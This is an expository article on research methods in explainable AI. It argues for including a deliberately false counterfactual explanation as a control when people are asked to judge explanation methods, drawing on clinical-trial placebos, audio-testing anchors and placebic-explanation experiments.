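# Using a deliberately inaccurate counterfactual explanation as a control in human studies of explanation methods

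## Counterfactual explanations and how people are asked to judge them

Explainable AI develops methods for explaining to people why a computer model gave a particular output, such as why a bank's software refused a loan or why an image classifier labelled a photograph "spider". One popular kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Researchers who invent methods for producing counterfactual explanations sometimes test them on people, often by asking how satisfying or trustworthy the explanations seem. These studies can include an inaccurate control, a deliberately false explanation shown to participants for comparison with the true ones.

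### The counterfactual and the foil

Much of the later work starts from a definition by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year but would have got it on £45,000. In general form, the explanation is that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had other, stated values and everything else had stayed the same. Because everything else is held fixed, anyone with access to the model can check the statement by changing the named values and running the model again. They don't need to understand the model's internals, which may involve millions of variables, or know what causes what in the world outside the model. Wachter and colleagues also wanted the change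 to be as small as possible, though they allowed that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single closest one.

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a model that computes 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + savings, with income and savings in units of £10,000. The lender approves the loan if the score is at least 6. An applicant with an income of £30,000, one missed payment and £10,000 in savings scores 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, so the lender refuses the loan. Here are three things the lender might tell the applicant.

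| Statement | Score after the change | Model's output | True of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With no missed payment you would have been approved" | 6 − 0 + 1 = 7 | approve | yes |
| "With an income of £40,000 you would have been approved" | 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 | approve | yes |
| "With savings of £20,000 you would have been approved" | 6 − 3 + 2 = 5 | refuse | no |

The first two are accurate counterfactuals. The third could serve as an inaccurate control, and readers can't tell from its wording that it is wrong. More savings move the score in the right direction, but savings would have had to reach £30,000 to change the decision.

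Philosophers have a related idea, contrastive explanation. Lipton observed in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", and that the right answer depends on the "that". The event that happened is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one rather than another country that was just as dry. The government's failure to store food might explain that. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for the fact as against the foil, so it can be much shorter than a full causal explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what philosophy and psychology know about explanation, gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why the program labelled a picture "spider" rather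 than "beetle", it is enough to mention the eight legs, since beetles have six, and leave out the eyes, wings and stingers.

For the refused applicant the foil is approval, and "With no missed payment you would have been approved" answers the question "Why refusal rather than approval?", so it is both counterfactual and contrastive. But a contrastive explanation can also cite a difference without implying what the model would have done after any change, as the remark about eight legs does. The foil can even be another person's case. Lipton asks why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, and the answer is that only Smith had untreated syphilis. Miller separates the terms by using "counterfactual" for a cause that did not occur and "foil" for an outcome that did not occur. Other authors use the terms more loosely. For example, *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter,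 2019) presents "How could I alter the data to get outcome X?" as a request for a contrastive explanation, though the answer would be a counterfactual.

The distinction rarely matters when a model has only two possible outputs, because there is only one foil. It matters more when there are several. In *iFlip* (2026), a study of counterfactuals for text, participants judged altered news sentences that a model had sorted into business, sports, world, and science or technology. An edit that changes the model's output from "business" to "sports" does not explain why the model chose "business" rather than "world".

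### Scores that need no participants

Developers mostly evaluate counterfactuals by computation. The basic measure is validity, which is whether the stated change flips the model's output. *FlowCF* (2026), which presents a method for tables of mixed data, reports validity as the share of explained cases in which the output flips. For models that output a number instead of a category, the benchmark *CEL* (2026) uses the average gap between the counterfactual's intended and actual outputs.

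Counterfactual methods often fail to produce a valid counterfactual. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, ran an established method on three public datasets and obtained valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in an obesity dataset and 25 of 60 heart patients. They drew the explanations for their user study from these successes, so participants judged only statements that were true of the model.

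Proximity and sparsity both describe how small the change is. Proximity is the distance between the original input and the altered one, often measured as the sum of the absolute differences across all features. Sparsity is the number of features that differ. One counterfactual can be sparser than another but further from the original input. For example, our applicant could have got the loan with savings of £30,000, which changes one feature by two units, or with an income of £35,000 and savings of £20,000, which changes two features by a total of one and a half units.

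Neither measure tests whether a statement is true. Each of the three statements in the table changes one feature by one unit, so the false one ties with the true ones on both measures. Developers usually put the features on a common scale first, because a missed payment and £10,000 are not comparable units. That would break the tie on distance, but someone would still have to run the model to find out which statement was false.

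People may also not care much whether a counterfactual's changes are small. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by a group at the University of Ulm in which participants rated counterfactuals with two or three changes well above those with one. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a later user study by Tominaga and colleagues, which found that counterfactuals tuned for proximity and sparsity often did not match users' preferences. When Liedeker and colleagues compared seven computed measures with human ratings, the correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, they could reliably detect only large correlations (about 0.5 or more), so modest ones may well exist, but they would probably have detected a measure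 that could stand in well for human judgement.

The last common score is plausibility, which has several definitions. In *CEL* it means that the altered input looks like real data, as judged by a statistical model of the dataset. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, found developers using the word for closeness to the original input, for being typical of the data as a whole, and for resembling a prototype of the other class. These meanings can conflict. Keane and colleagues give the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with two rooms but makes no sense. When Delaney and colleagues asked people to create their own counterfactuals for misclassified images, the participants made larger, meaningful edits rather than minimal ones, moving the image towards a typical member of the other class.

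### True of the model, or convincing to the reader

In research with human participants, plausibility is better understood as how convincing an explanation seems to the reader. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model does. For a single counterfactual, faithfulness depends largely on validity, which is whether the change flips the model's output.

An explanation can be plausible without being accurate, and the reverse is also possible. The statement about £20,000 in savings is false of the lender's model, but it sounds like something a lender would care about. An applicant may also find it hard to believe that one missed payment weighs more than £20,000 in the bank, although this model gives the missed payment three points and the savings two.

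Miller makes a related distinction between explaining how a decision came about and justifying it, which means showing that the decision was good. He also notes that someone who mainly wants to win a user's trust might do better with a convincing explanation than with the true cause. This is a good reason to measure how convincing an explanation is separately from whether it gives the true cause. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis on building explanations into neural networks, recommends involving users only after a method has shown some connection to the network's real decision process, because otherwise the explanations can mislead people and make them trust the system too much. Studies that use an inaccurate control deliberately depart from this recommendation to get a comparison.

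Participants need to know whether they are judging a claim about the model's behavior or about the correct answer. The instructions in *iFlip* defined a "change in prediction" as a change in the model's label, not in the correct label. Without such an instruction, a participant who reads about the refused loan may judge whether the lender's policy is sensible.

### What participants do

In a forced choice, the participant sees two or more explanations of the same decision and must pick one. This is quick, but it does not show whether the chosen explanation was good or only better than the alternatives. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, reviewed published evaluations and complained that many used either a yes-or-no question about whether something was explainable or a choice between the new method and a clearly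 worse baseline, such as one with grammatical errors or logical flaws. Participants who choose the new method over an ungrammatical baseline may be choosing it for its grammar.

Participants can also be asked to rank several options. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations in smart environments, 17 people recruited through personal contacts took part in 15-minute interviews and ranked three slips of paper for each of six scenes. One slip had a causal explanation, one had a counterfactual explanation, and one represented no explanation. Unlike a forced choice among three options, a ranking shows which came second, but it does not show how much better participants judged one option to be than the next.

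Rating scales do give a rough measure of how far apart explanations are. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 people each rate 12 counterfactuals on a four-point scale. Participants rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues had 206 people rate 30 scenarios on eight scales, including feasibility, consistency, fairness and overall satisfaction.

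However, more scales do not necessarily provide more information. In Liedeker and colleagues' data, a single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation across the five questions, and they averaged all five into one score. Domnich and colleagues found that nearly all their scales were correlated, and suspected that people grade an explanation as a whole, so that a participant who likes it tends to rate it higher on every scale.

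Researchers can also easily write a full questionnaire without asking whether the counterfactual is true. Liedeker and colleagues asked participants about the accuracy of the model's prediction, not of the explanation. Domnich and colleagues came closer with a scale they called "trust", which measured whether participants believed that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. For the refused applicant, this is nearly the same as asking whether the counterfactual is valid, but the applicant cannot run the model to check.

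Other tasks have a right answer. In forward simulation, participants use what they learned from the explanations to predict the model's output for a given input. Suppose someone has read the false statement about savings and then sees a new applicant with an income of £30,000, one missed payment and £20,000 in savings. If they believed the statement, they will wrongly predict approval. Their prediction gives the researcher some evidence of how well they understand the model, whatever they thought of the explanation.

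Such tasks are harder to succeed at. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) split 236 people into four groups and showed them an AI's house-price predictions. One group saw no explanation, one saw scores for the importance of each feature, one saw ordinary counterfactuals, and one saw counterfactuals that gave a range of values. While the predictions and explanations were on screen, the group with ranges estimated the true prices better than the group with no explanation. When the researchers took both away and asked participants what the AI would predict for further houses, the groups did not differ significantly.

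Röber's team also point to earlier studies in which ordinary counterfactuals did not measurably improve understanding, even though self-reports had tended to favour them. But *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* describes two experiments by Warren and colleagues, with over 330 participants in total, in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions compared with causal explanations or no explanation. Still, a good rating is poor evidence that a participant could pass a prediction test.

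### How often anyone runs such a study

People mix up two figures about user testing of counterfactual methods, 21% and 7%. Both come from a survey by Keane and colleagues, which covered 100 methods and 117 papers. Of the 117 papers, 36 (31%) included a user study, but many of these tested counterfactuals in general rather than the output of a particular method. The 21% refers to papers that did test a particular method. The survey's abstract applies this figure to the 100 methods, but the body counts 25 such papers, which is 21% of 117. The 7% refers to the 7 of the 100 method papers that compared one method with another in user tests.

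Later authors have sometimes misreported the 7% as the share of methods with any user testing. The abstract by Delaney and colleagues reads that way, although the body of their paper is correct, and Röber and colleagues repeat the broader claim. In 2021, only about a quarter of the method papers had a user test of the method, and hardly any could show that people did better with it than with a rival.

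Papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite that survey for counterfactual methods. Suh and colleagues published a newer count for explainable AI as a whole, based on a search of a large database with a librarian's help. Of 18,254 papers, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. The 0.7% figure is probably a severe undercount, because the search would have missed any paper that describes its user study only in the main text. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five had evaluated with users, which is close to the figures for counterfactual methods. Of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part.

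## Why a stated preference needs a known-bad comparison

Suppose researchers show 100 people two explanations of the same loan refusal, one from method A and one from method B, and 60 choose A's. That result alone doesn't show that A describes the lender's model more accurately. People may choose an explanation because it is short or well written, because it mentions something familiar like income, or because it fits what they already believed about lenders, and some may click without reading. To learn whether accuracy played any part, the researchers need at least one comparison in which they already know which explanation is accurate.

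### How different reasons give the same result

If B's explanation describes the model incorrectly, 20 of 100 participants might notice and choose A's. If the other 80 pick at random and split evenly, A gets 20 + 40 = 60 votes. A would also get 60 votes if both explanations were true but A's was shorter, 20 participants liked short explanations, and the other 80 picked at random and split evenly. Recruiting more people would make the 60% more precise but wouldn't show what caused it.

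The researchers could add an inaccurate control that is as long as A's explanation and written in the same style, and ask the same people to choose between the two. If 20 participants can spot a false explanation, A gets about 60 votes again. If those 20 were choosing by length, they no longer have a reason to prefer A, and it gets about 50. (With only 100 participants, chance could easily shift either result by five votes, so a real study would need a bigger sample.)

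For the refused applicant in the earlier example, "With savings of £30,000 you would have been approved" is true and "With savings of £20,000 you would have been approved" is false. The two statements differ by one digit, so a participant who prefers the true one can't be choosing it for its length, style or topic. Some people could still prefer it because they already find the larger sum more believable. Participants also need some way to notice the error, such as seeing a few of the lender's other decisions, or the true and false statements will look equally good.

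Careless participants can also distort the results. If the researchers shuffle the positions of the explanations, random clicking pulls every result towards 50–50 and hides real preferences. If they don't, participants who always click on the left can make it look as if people prefer the explanation shown there when nobody does.

People can even prefer the less accurate explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani on a biased model. Participants trusted the model almost ten times as much when shown misleading explanations as when shown truthful ones that revealed the bias.

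### Assay sensitivity

The 60–40 study may lack what medical researchers call assay sensitivity. In a clinical trial, this is the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The US Food and Drug Administration published this definition in *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guideline that an international group of experts wrote for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States. The guideline is still current in Europe, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

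The problem is most serious when a trial finds no difference. Suppose patients on a new antidepressant improve as much as patients on an established one. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have had any effect in this trial because the patients would have recovered anyway or didn't take their pills. Drugs for depression, anxiety and several other conditions do not reliably beat a placebo even in well-run trials. The FDA guideline recommends a trial with three groups, which receive the new drug, the established drug and a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effective drug. If the new drug then fails to beat the placebo, that counts against the drug rather than the trial.

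In a study of explanations, an accurate counterfactual can serve as the established drug and an inaccurate control as the placebo. The researchers know which one is accurate because they have run the model. If participants prefer the accurate one, the study can detect inaccuracy at least as large as the control's, so a tie between methods A and B becomes worth reporting.

A clear preference for A over B still needs a control, even though, according to the guideline, a drug trial that finds one treatment superior has thereby demonstrated its assay sensitivity. A drug trial measures an outcome that matters in itself, such as survival or symptoms, and a placebo resembles the drug as closely as possible in colour, weight, taste and smell, so little except the drug can account for a difference. In a study of stated preferences, the outcome is only a preference, and explanations from two methods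 may differ in length, wording and topic as well as accuracy. A's win therefore shows that participants could tell A from B, but not that they could tell accurate explanations from inaccurate ones. Showing that requires a comparison where accuracy is nearly the only difference.

### Anchors in listening tests

Audio engineers have a problem closer to this one, because their data are also opinions. When they compare ways of compressing sound, they often use MUSHRA (MUlti Stimulus test with Hidden Reference and Anchor). The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, sets out the rules in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015).

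A listener hears several versions of the same excerpt, about ten seconds long, and scores each from 0 to 100. One version is labelled "reference" and is the original recording. The unlabelled versions include the outputs of the systems under test, a second copy of the original (the hidden reference) and at least two copies that the engineers have degraded on purpose (the anchors). They filter out sound above 3.5 kHz for the low anchor, which makes it about as dull as an old telephone line, and above 7 kHz for the middle anchor.

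The engineers use these known cases to screen the listeners. They exclude anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the excerpts, or the middle anchor above 90 on more than 15%. But if more than a quarter of the listeners score the middle anchor above 90 on an excerpt, the filtering may not have damaged that excerpt much, and the engineers should not exclude anyone for their scores on it.

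The ITU standard also requires experimenters who find no difference between systems to show, with data, that this was not due to an insensitive test. Otherwise, the finding is not valid. Because anchors can influence the other scores, the standard calls for anchors whose faults resemble those of the systems under test. For counterfactual explanations, this suggests using controls with mistakes that real methods make, such as a change slightly too small to flip the model's output.

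The screening rule is harder to apply to explanations. Readers can't see that a statement about savings is false the way anyone with normal hearing can hear that a recording is muffled. The ITU standard also recommends experienced listeners and warns that the results strictly hold only for the group who took part, whereas explanations are usually meant for ordinary people. If researchers drop everyone who preferred the false explanation, the remaining participants will be more attentive or better informed than the eventual readers, and the screening will be partly responsible for A's victory over the control. The exception is easier to apply. If a large share of participants prefer the false explanation in some item, the researchers should suspect the item before they blame the participants.

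### What each pattern of results allows one to conclude

Two methods, A and B, and a control give three comparisons. The table assumes that the control makes a false claim about the model but is otherwise similar to the explanations from A and B, and that participants had some way to notice the error. It also assumes that the explanations from A and B are mostly true, unless a row suggests otherwise. "Tie" means that the study found no clear difference, and A and B can be swapped throughout.

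| A against B | A against control | B against control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred | A preferred | B preferred | Participants responded to the inaccuracy, and both methods beat a false explanation. People prefer A to B, but the reason is still open. |
| Tie | A preferred | B preferred | The study could detect a false explanation but found no difference between A and B. If there is one, it is probably smaller or of another kind. |
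| Tie | Tie | Tie | Nothing about A and B. The study did not detect even a known falsehood. |
| A preferred | A preferred | Tie | A beats a false explanation and B does not. B's explanations may be inaccurate, or true but unconvincing. Running the model will show which. |
| A preferred | Tie | Tie | People prefer A to B, but there is no evidence that accuracy is the reason. |
| A preferred | Tie | Control preferred | People liked a false explanation as much as A's and more than B's, so something other than accuracy drove their choices. |
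| Any result | Control preferred | Control preferred | Either people found a falsehood more convincing than the truth, or the researchers made a mistake, such as using a control that was true after all. |

Most researchers hope for the result in the top row, but it is easy to read too much into it. If a study shows only explanations that are true of the model, as Liedeker and colleagues' did, accuracy in this sense cannot be why people prefer A to B. The comparisons with the control show that participants cared about accuracy and could judge it to some extent. They must prefer A for another reason, which may be a good one. For example, A might suggest changes that an applicant could actually make.

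Some researchers will want to keep the methods' failures in the study because real users would see them. They can run the model on every explanation to check whether it is true, then analyze the pairs with two true explanations separately from the pairs with only one. If participants prefer A only when B's explanation is false, accuracy is the likely reason, but if they prefer A by the same margin in both sets of pairs, it probably isn't.

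### Checking attention, checking sensitivity and setting a floor

Researchers use known-bad items for three purposes, and an item that serves one of them well may be useless for another.

The simplest use of a known-bad explanation is to check whether participants are reading. Buçinca and colleagues included common-sense questions such as "What color is the sky?" in their questionnaires, and excluded 17 of 200 people from one experiment and 11 of 113 from another based on their answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants compared three explanations for each of ten claims, and two additional items served as attention checks. An absurd explanation works well as a check because anyone who reads it will reject it. But a participant who passes such a check may still be unable to tell that a counterfactual is false.

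A control that tests whether the study can detect inaccuracy has to be much less obvious. It also helps to know how much inaccuracy the study can detect, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The researchers showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The explanation was a colored highlight over the stretch that mattered. For some groups, the researchers moved the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

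| Highlight in the right place | Correct predictions (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The groups whose highlights were 70% and 55% correct did clearly worse than the group with fully correct highlights. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with about 50 people in each group. If the researchers had used the 55% highlights as their only control, they would rightly have concluded that the study could detect inaccuracy, but they couldn't have said whether a method that is 85% correct is worse than a perfect one. Similarly, if A and B tie in a preference study and both clearly beat a badly wrong control, one may still be modestly more accurate than the other. Using two controls, one slightly wrong and one very wrong, would give a better idea of what the study can detect, much as audio engineers use two anchors.

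A known-bad explanation can set a floor. If 70% of people call A's explanations satisfying and 65% say the same of false ones, A is only five points above the floor. Some studies also set a ceiling. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an AI agent's next move and compared explanations in pairs. The researchers expected a fixed template to do worst and explanations by a human expert to do best, with their own method close to the expert. The template put the steps of a decision path into words, so it set a floor for helpfulness but did not test whether people would reject a false explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses an earlier study of people trying to spot deception in text, in which some participants saw words highlighted at random. It values each kind of explanation by how much people's accuracy changed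 when they had it, so the random highlights show how much highlighting alone can change accuracy.

The control is there mainly to test the study. The main result should be the comparison between A and B, or between A and the best existing method, and the comparison with the control helps readers interpret it. Beating a deliberately false explanation is easy, so a researcher whose main result is that comparison deserves Suh and colleagues' complaint about clearly worse baselines. But a method that fails to beat the control has a problem that its developers should want to know about.

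In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) call false explanations "generally not appropriate as a baseline", although they would like to see studies that compare different kinds of bad explanation. Measuring a method's benefit against a false explanation can exaggerate it, because false explanations can do harm. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially if they weren't experts. Suppose people predict a model's output correctly 60% of the time without an explanation, 50% of the time after a false one and 62% of the time after one from method A. Method A is 12 points better than the false explanation but only 2 points better than no explanation. The FDA guideline covers a similar case, in which the supposedly inactive base of a skin cream is harmful, and suggests adding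 a group that gets no treatment. Researchers who want to measure benefit should likewise include a group without explanations, and keep the false explanation as a test of sensitivity.

### Should tasks with right answers replace preference?

A more radical proposal is to test what people can do instead of asking what they prefer. Much of the case for this comes from two 2020 papers.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), 32 undergraduates predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews or guessed people's incomes. They made predictions before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods, giving 2,166 responses in total. Few methods clearly helped. LIME, which lists how much each feature contributed, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points, and a method based on similar past cases raised it by almost 10 points when participants had to predict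 what the model would do with an altered input. Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". A combination of four methods got some of the highest ratings, yet it changed accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points, give or take 10.

This paper does not establish that ratings fail to predict understanding, though people often cite it for that claim. For film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A gain of 5 points per step would be large across a seven-point scale, so the data are consistent with ratings being either useless or quite informative. Hase and Bansal note that they had not ruled out an association.

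Buçinca and colleagues found a clearer conflict between preference and performance. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether the fat content was above a given percentage. The AI explained its answer with either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. When 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, 62% preferred the AI that gave examples. In a second experiment, 65 other people saw the AI's answer and explanation and then judged the meal themselves, and 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But they were worse at catching the AI's errors with ingredient lists. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredients and 63% of the time with examples. The main results of both experiments held when the researchers repeated them.

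They suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. Participants who had to predict the AI's answer found the ingredient lists more demanding, and may have preferred the examples because they took less work. People who only had to judge the meal could skip a demanding explanation and accept the AI's answer. If so, effort, like length and familiarity, can affect which explanation people prefer regardless of its accuracy.

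Later work mostly supports the distinction between liking an explanation and learning from it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tended to make people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they actually understood it. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison in which people's ratings of how explainable a system was correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with task accuracy. Shymanski and colleagues found that people given explanations with real content made better decisions about when to claim a US pension than people given empty ones, though both groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. The same group's earlier study with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), had a similar outcome.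 In the pension study, people who had done well tended to rate the explanations as more helpful, so those ratings may partly have measured their performance.

Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the highlights correlated with their success at predicting the AI only in the group whose highlights were fully correct. The analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds up, ratings are least informative when explanations are wrong, and a researcher who relies on ratings alone would not find out.

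These are good reasons to prefer a performance task when the claim is that explanations help people understand a model or make better decisions, but they don't justify dropping the control, because performance tasks can be insensitive too. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether a model would label hotel reviews genuine or fake. For a simple model, people who had seen the weight it gave to each word were right 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% for people who had seen no explanation. The researchers also asked participants to edit the reviews to make the model less confident. People who had seen the weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 points on average, against 5.9 for those who had seen no explanation. They had learned something about the model that the prediction task did not detect, and a researcher who used only that task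 might have concluded that the weights were worthless.

Tasks with a right answer can also lead to different conclusions. In the experiments with meals, people predicted the AI's answers correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and the difference appeared only when they had to make their own decisions. Even when explanations improve performance, the information in them may not be the cause. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that explanations may make people pay more attention to the task, and that Hase and Bansal had no control for this. In the experiments it describes, one group saw an uninformative map of each image instead of a real explanation.

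Preference is still worth measuring if the question is which explanation people would choose to read or be willing to accept. A choice also takes seconds, while the hotel-review study took each participant 90 minutes. Adding an inaccurate control makes a preference question more like a test, because researchers can mark a participant's choice between a true counterfactual and a false one as right or wrong.

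## Choosing the control: no explanation, an empty one, an irrelevant one or a false one

Besides a false explanation, researchers who want a known-bad comparison can use no explanation, an empty sentence worded as a reason, something irrelevant, or a true explanation that compares the decision with an unhelpful alternative. Each of these controls lacks something different, so a method can easily beat one and still tie with another.

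Suppose a study is testing the explanation "With no missed payment you would have been approved", which is true of the lender's model. The researchers could compare it with any of these five controls.

| Control | What the refused applicant reads | True of the model? | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | "We have refused your application." | It gives no reason | Everything |
| Placebic explanation | "With a high enough score you would have been approved." | Yes | Information about what to change |
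| Irrelevant explanation | "If you had applied in spring you would have been approved." | No | Truth, and any connection with lending |
| True explanation with an unhelpful foil | "We approved someone who earns £100,000, and you earn £30,000." | Yes | A useful comparison |
| Inaccurate control | "With savings of £20,000 you would have been approved." | No | Truth |

The statements about the high score and the high earner are true. Participants who prefer the statement about the missed payment to either of them want more useful information, but they might like a false statement just as much if it sounded equally useful. The statement about spring is false, but anyone can reject it without knowing how this lender makes decisions. Of the five, only the statement about savings tests whether participants respond to accuracy when both explanations sound relevant.

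### No explanation

Comparing explanations with no explanation answers the practical question of whether people are better off having them. But it holds very little constant. People who get an explanation also have more to read, spend longer on the task and may feel that someone has made an effort for them, and any of these could affect their answers.

Giving the control group no explanation can also change other parts of the study. In the chess study by Shymanski, Brue and Sen, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, most of the screen blurred for a moment whenever an explanation appeared. People who got no explanations weren't interrupted and could move on faster. The researchers suspect that annoyance at the interruption is partly why people who got explanations were no more satisfied than people who got none.

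The mismatch was bigger in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), which analysed data from 280 people who had corrected the moves of an AI agent in a simple computer game. The agent had to collect coloured balls and avoid lava. After each round of corrections, the system proposed a new version of the agent, which could be better or worse than the old one. Three groups watched both versions play and chose which to keep. The control group saw only a notice about the update and had to accept it. People who watched the versions play on a board chosen to bring out their differences ended up with better agents, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 8.11 for the control group. Part of that gap may be due to the demonstrations, and part to being able to reject a bad version. Giving the control group the same choice, without a demonstration, would have separated the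 two effects.

People who have seen no explanation also can't rate how satisfying it was, so Solomon and colleagues left their control group out of the satisfaction questionnaire. In a ranking task, however, "no explanation" can be one of the options, as it was in the smart-environment study. But someone who ranks an explanation above none may only be showing that they would like to be told something.

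### An explanation with no content

A placebic explanation keeps the form of an explanation but removes the information. The idea comes from an experiment at a library photocopier, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people about to use the machine and asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The experimenter gave no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the request was for 5 pages, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. People were less willing to accept the empty reason when the request was for 20 pages.

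This result is weak evidence that people will accept any explanation, though writers on explainable AI often cite it as a warning that they will. With five pages to copy, only 15 people heard no reason and 15 heard the empty one, so the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people. The experiment also measured whether people did a small favour, and someone can let a stranger go first without thinking the reason is a good one. Finally, each person heard at most one reason. A forced choice would show two side by side, which would make the emptiness of "because I have to make copies" much easier to notice.

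Later photocopier experiments also suggest that people listen to the reason. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by Folkes, describes four studies based on the same design. In the first, with 82 people, the kind of reason the experimenter gave affected how many people agreed. The original study is far better known than this replication. A blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), reports 1,514 citations of the original and says that journal articles in several applied fields still mention it without scepticism.

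*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw explanations with some content, such as that the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs.

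| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed strongly | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues cautiously concluded that placebic explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. With ten people per group, the study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference, and twice as many people agreed strongly after real explanations as after placebic ones. The placebic text also wasn't quite empty, because it told people that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation". The four who then chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

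The diet study also shows why a placebic control can't test accuracy. The app was a mock-up with simulated recommendations, so although the "real" explanations gave more information than the placebic ones, there was no working algorithm for them to describe. The researchers recommend a placebic baseline for testing whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or merely from its presence.

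Empty explanations don't always have the same effect. Shymanski and colleagues describe two studies of them. In Liu's study, empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when people thought they came from a machine. In the study by Pias and colleagues, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often after a placebic explanation than after none. In a large 2020 experiment that included a simple "placebo explanation", real explanations, which showed how much each input feature contributed, were only marginally useful for the task.

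Shymanski's group compared all three conditions in a chess study and a pension study, each with a practice session followed by a test without explanations. In the chess study, people solved puzzles involving two tactics, one of which was the fork, where one piece attacks two others at once. One placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", which people already knew because the AI had recommended the move. The informative version, which the researchers call "actionable", was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." In the pension study, 189 people in three equal groups chose the best age for someone to claim a US pension. The placebic text said the best age was the one that paid most. The informative text gave the reason, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

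| | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score during practice (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess score in the test (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Average error in the pension test, in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

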